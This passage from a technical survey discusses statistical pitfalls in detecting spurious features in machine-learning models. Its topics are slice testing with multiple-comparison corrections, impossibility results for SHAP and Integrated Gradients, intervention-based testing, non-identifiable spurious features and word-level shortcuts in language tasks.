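| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 8 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 11 | 42% |

Fresh data avoids most of this loss. The developer uses the first dataset to choose one slice, writes down a rule for membership, and collects 50 new examples that fit the rule. Six errors are then enough, because the developer runs only one test. If the developer instead tests the ten most suspicious slices, each needs eight errors. The new examples must have played no part in the search, including the choice of settings.

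The membership rule matters because any imperfect model fails on the group of exactly those examples it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues compare a complaint about such a group to overfitting. Without another way to describe the group, nobody can tell which new examples belong to it, so nobody can check the complaint on new data.

If new data are scarce, a developer can instead correct for having searched many groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, repeatedly resample the test data and record the largest deviation across all the groups. They use these to set margins of error that hold for every group at once, so a user can look at all the groups before deciding which to report. In large samples, the chance that any margin is wrong approaches the chosen level, such as 5%.

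They also offer a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups, much like the statistical filter in UNMASK. They used it to audit COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on data from 6,781 people. They checked 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false-positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false alarms to 10%.

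These corrections need a list of groups in advance, which an interactive search may not have. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) therefore uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

### What an attribution says about a change

A developer who sees a high attribution score for a watermark may expect the model's output to change if the watermark changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such predictions can be no better than guessing for a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image or the training data, and both have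 two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes being studied. The model must also come from a family rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way satisfies

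specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior when it is present, and specificity is the chance of reporting that it is absent when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and the theorem rules out any better trade-off.

This invented example shows how the proof works. Three models score an X-ray with a watermark of strength 0.6, and the baseline is the same X-ray without the watermark. Only the watermark differs, so by completeness its attribution in each model is the model's output at 0.6 minus the output at 0.

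| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but slightly fading the watermark changes only B's output. B and C respond identically to small changes, but B's attribution is 0.8 and C's is 0.

In this example, the attribution does give the correct effect of completely removing the watermark, but with more than one feature it can get that effect wrong too. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an X-ray shows both a drain and a monitor cable or neither, and 0 if it shows only one. Adding a drain lowers the output by 1 when there is no cable and raises it by 1 when there is one. For an X-ray with both, SHAP with a baseline X-ray that has neither averages these two effects and gives the drain a score of 0, although erasing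 the drain would change the output from 1 to 0.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature's SHAP score can be 0 on every example in a dataset even though the model depends on it. It proposes shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. A small average score then guarantees that the feature has little effect. The shuffling is easy for a table of measurements, but shuffling every pixel separately would turn photographs into noise.

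Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but were no better than guessing on images. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes to the input. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about cues that cover many pixels, such as a chest drain.

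In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. They prove that neither a gradient nor a counterfactual for a single input is informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Both become informative if the developer knows that the model's output can't change too abruptly. Without that knowledge, a counterfactual still shows that one particular edit changes the answer, but it gives little information about other inputs.

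### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the feature and rerun the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and a developer wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. Trying n random values detects such a change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each try has at least a 40% chance of revealing the change, and five tries have at least a 92% chance. There are no false alarms, because the output never changes if the model ignores the feature.

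The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Testing a single edit, such as erasing the whole watermark, takes only two runs, one on the original image and one on the edited image. Using attribution maps or other tools to suggest a cue, then testing that cue directly, therefore takes much less computation than trying every possible change.

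Testing one model may not show which features another model uses. If drains and cables almost always appear together, two equally accurate models may differ, with one relying on drains and the other on cables. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

### Data that fit two explanations

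Knowing exactly which features a model uses doesn't show which are spurious. Suppose 1,000 images of handwritten digits have labels that depend on either the digit's shape or its colour. Both features match the label in 640 images, only the shape matches in 160, only the colour in 160, and neither in 40. Swapping "shape" and "colour" leaves these counts the same, so a program given only the counts can't determine which feature is spurious.

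The problem remains when one feature predicts the label better than the other. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the shape matches the label 75% of the time and the colour 85%. The data combine two sources of equal size, and the table shows two ways the data could have arisen.

| What determines the label | Feature | Match in source 1 | Match in source 2 | Match overall |
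|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, with some noise | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour, with some noise | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both explanations produce exactly the same combined data. Lin and colleagues prove that another process with different spurious features could always have produced the same inputs and labels. A method that claims to identify spurious features from such data must therefore assume something more, such as that the spurious feature is easier to learn.

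They tested one such method, EIIL, which tries to infer the sources from a biased model. On test data where the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong label, EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% when shape determined the label but 17.8% when colour did. IRM, which was given the true sources, scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Knowing each image's source helps here because only the spurious feature matches the label more often in one source than in the other. It would not help if the spurious feature matched the label equally often in both.

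### Is "amazing" a shortcut?

Language makes it even harder to say which correlations are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for sorting reviews, but they object to using it as evidence that a model understands language.

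They looked for such correlations in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three balanced labels, using a Bonferroni correction for its 28,000 different words. A word that appears 100 times has to occur with one label about 57% of the time to count as significant, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. Even "for" and "to" were strongly associated with the neutral label. When they gave a trained model one word at a time, the probability of the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

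Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Counting words can't reveal this difference, so Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

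Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a similar distinction between irrelevant words, such as a director's name in a film review, and words like "not", which a model needs but should not rely on alone. Changing the director's name should not change the output, so if it does, the model has a problem. But removing "not" often changes the correct answer, and then the output should change too.

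To test whether a model relies too heavily on a necessary feature, researchers have to keep the feature and change the words around it, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found that, on sentence pairs that share many words but where the first sentence does not imply the second, RoBERTa-large was correct 93.6% of the time in ordinary test data. It was correct on only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS, which also contains constructions that were rare in the training data. The lower score may partly reflect trouble with unfamiliar grammar, so it isn't enough on its own to measure how much the model relies on shared words.
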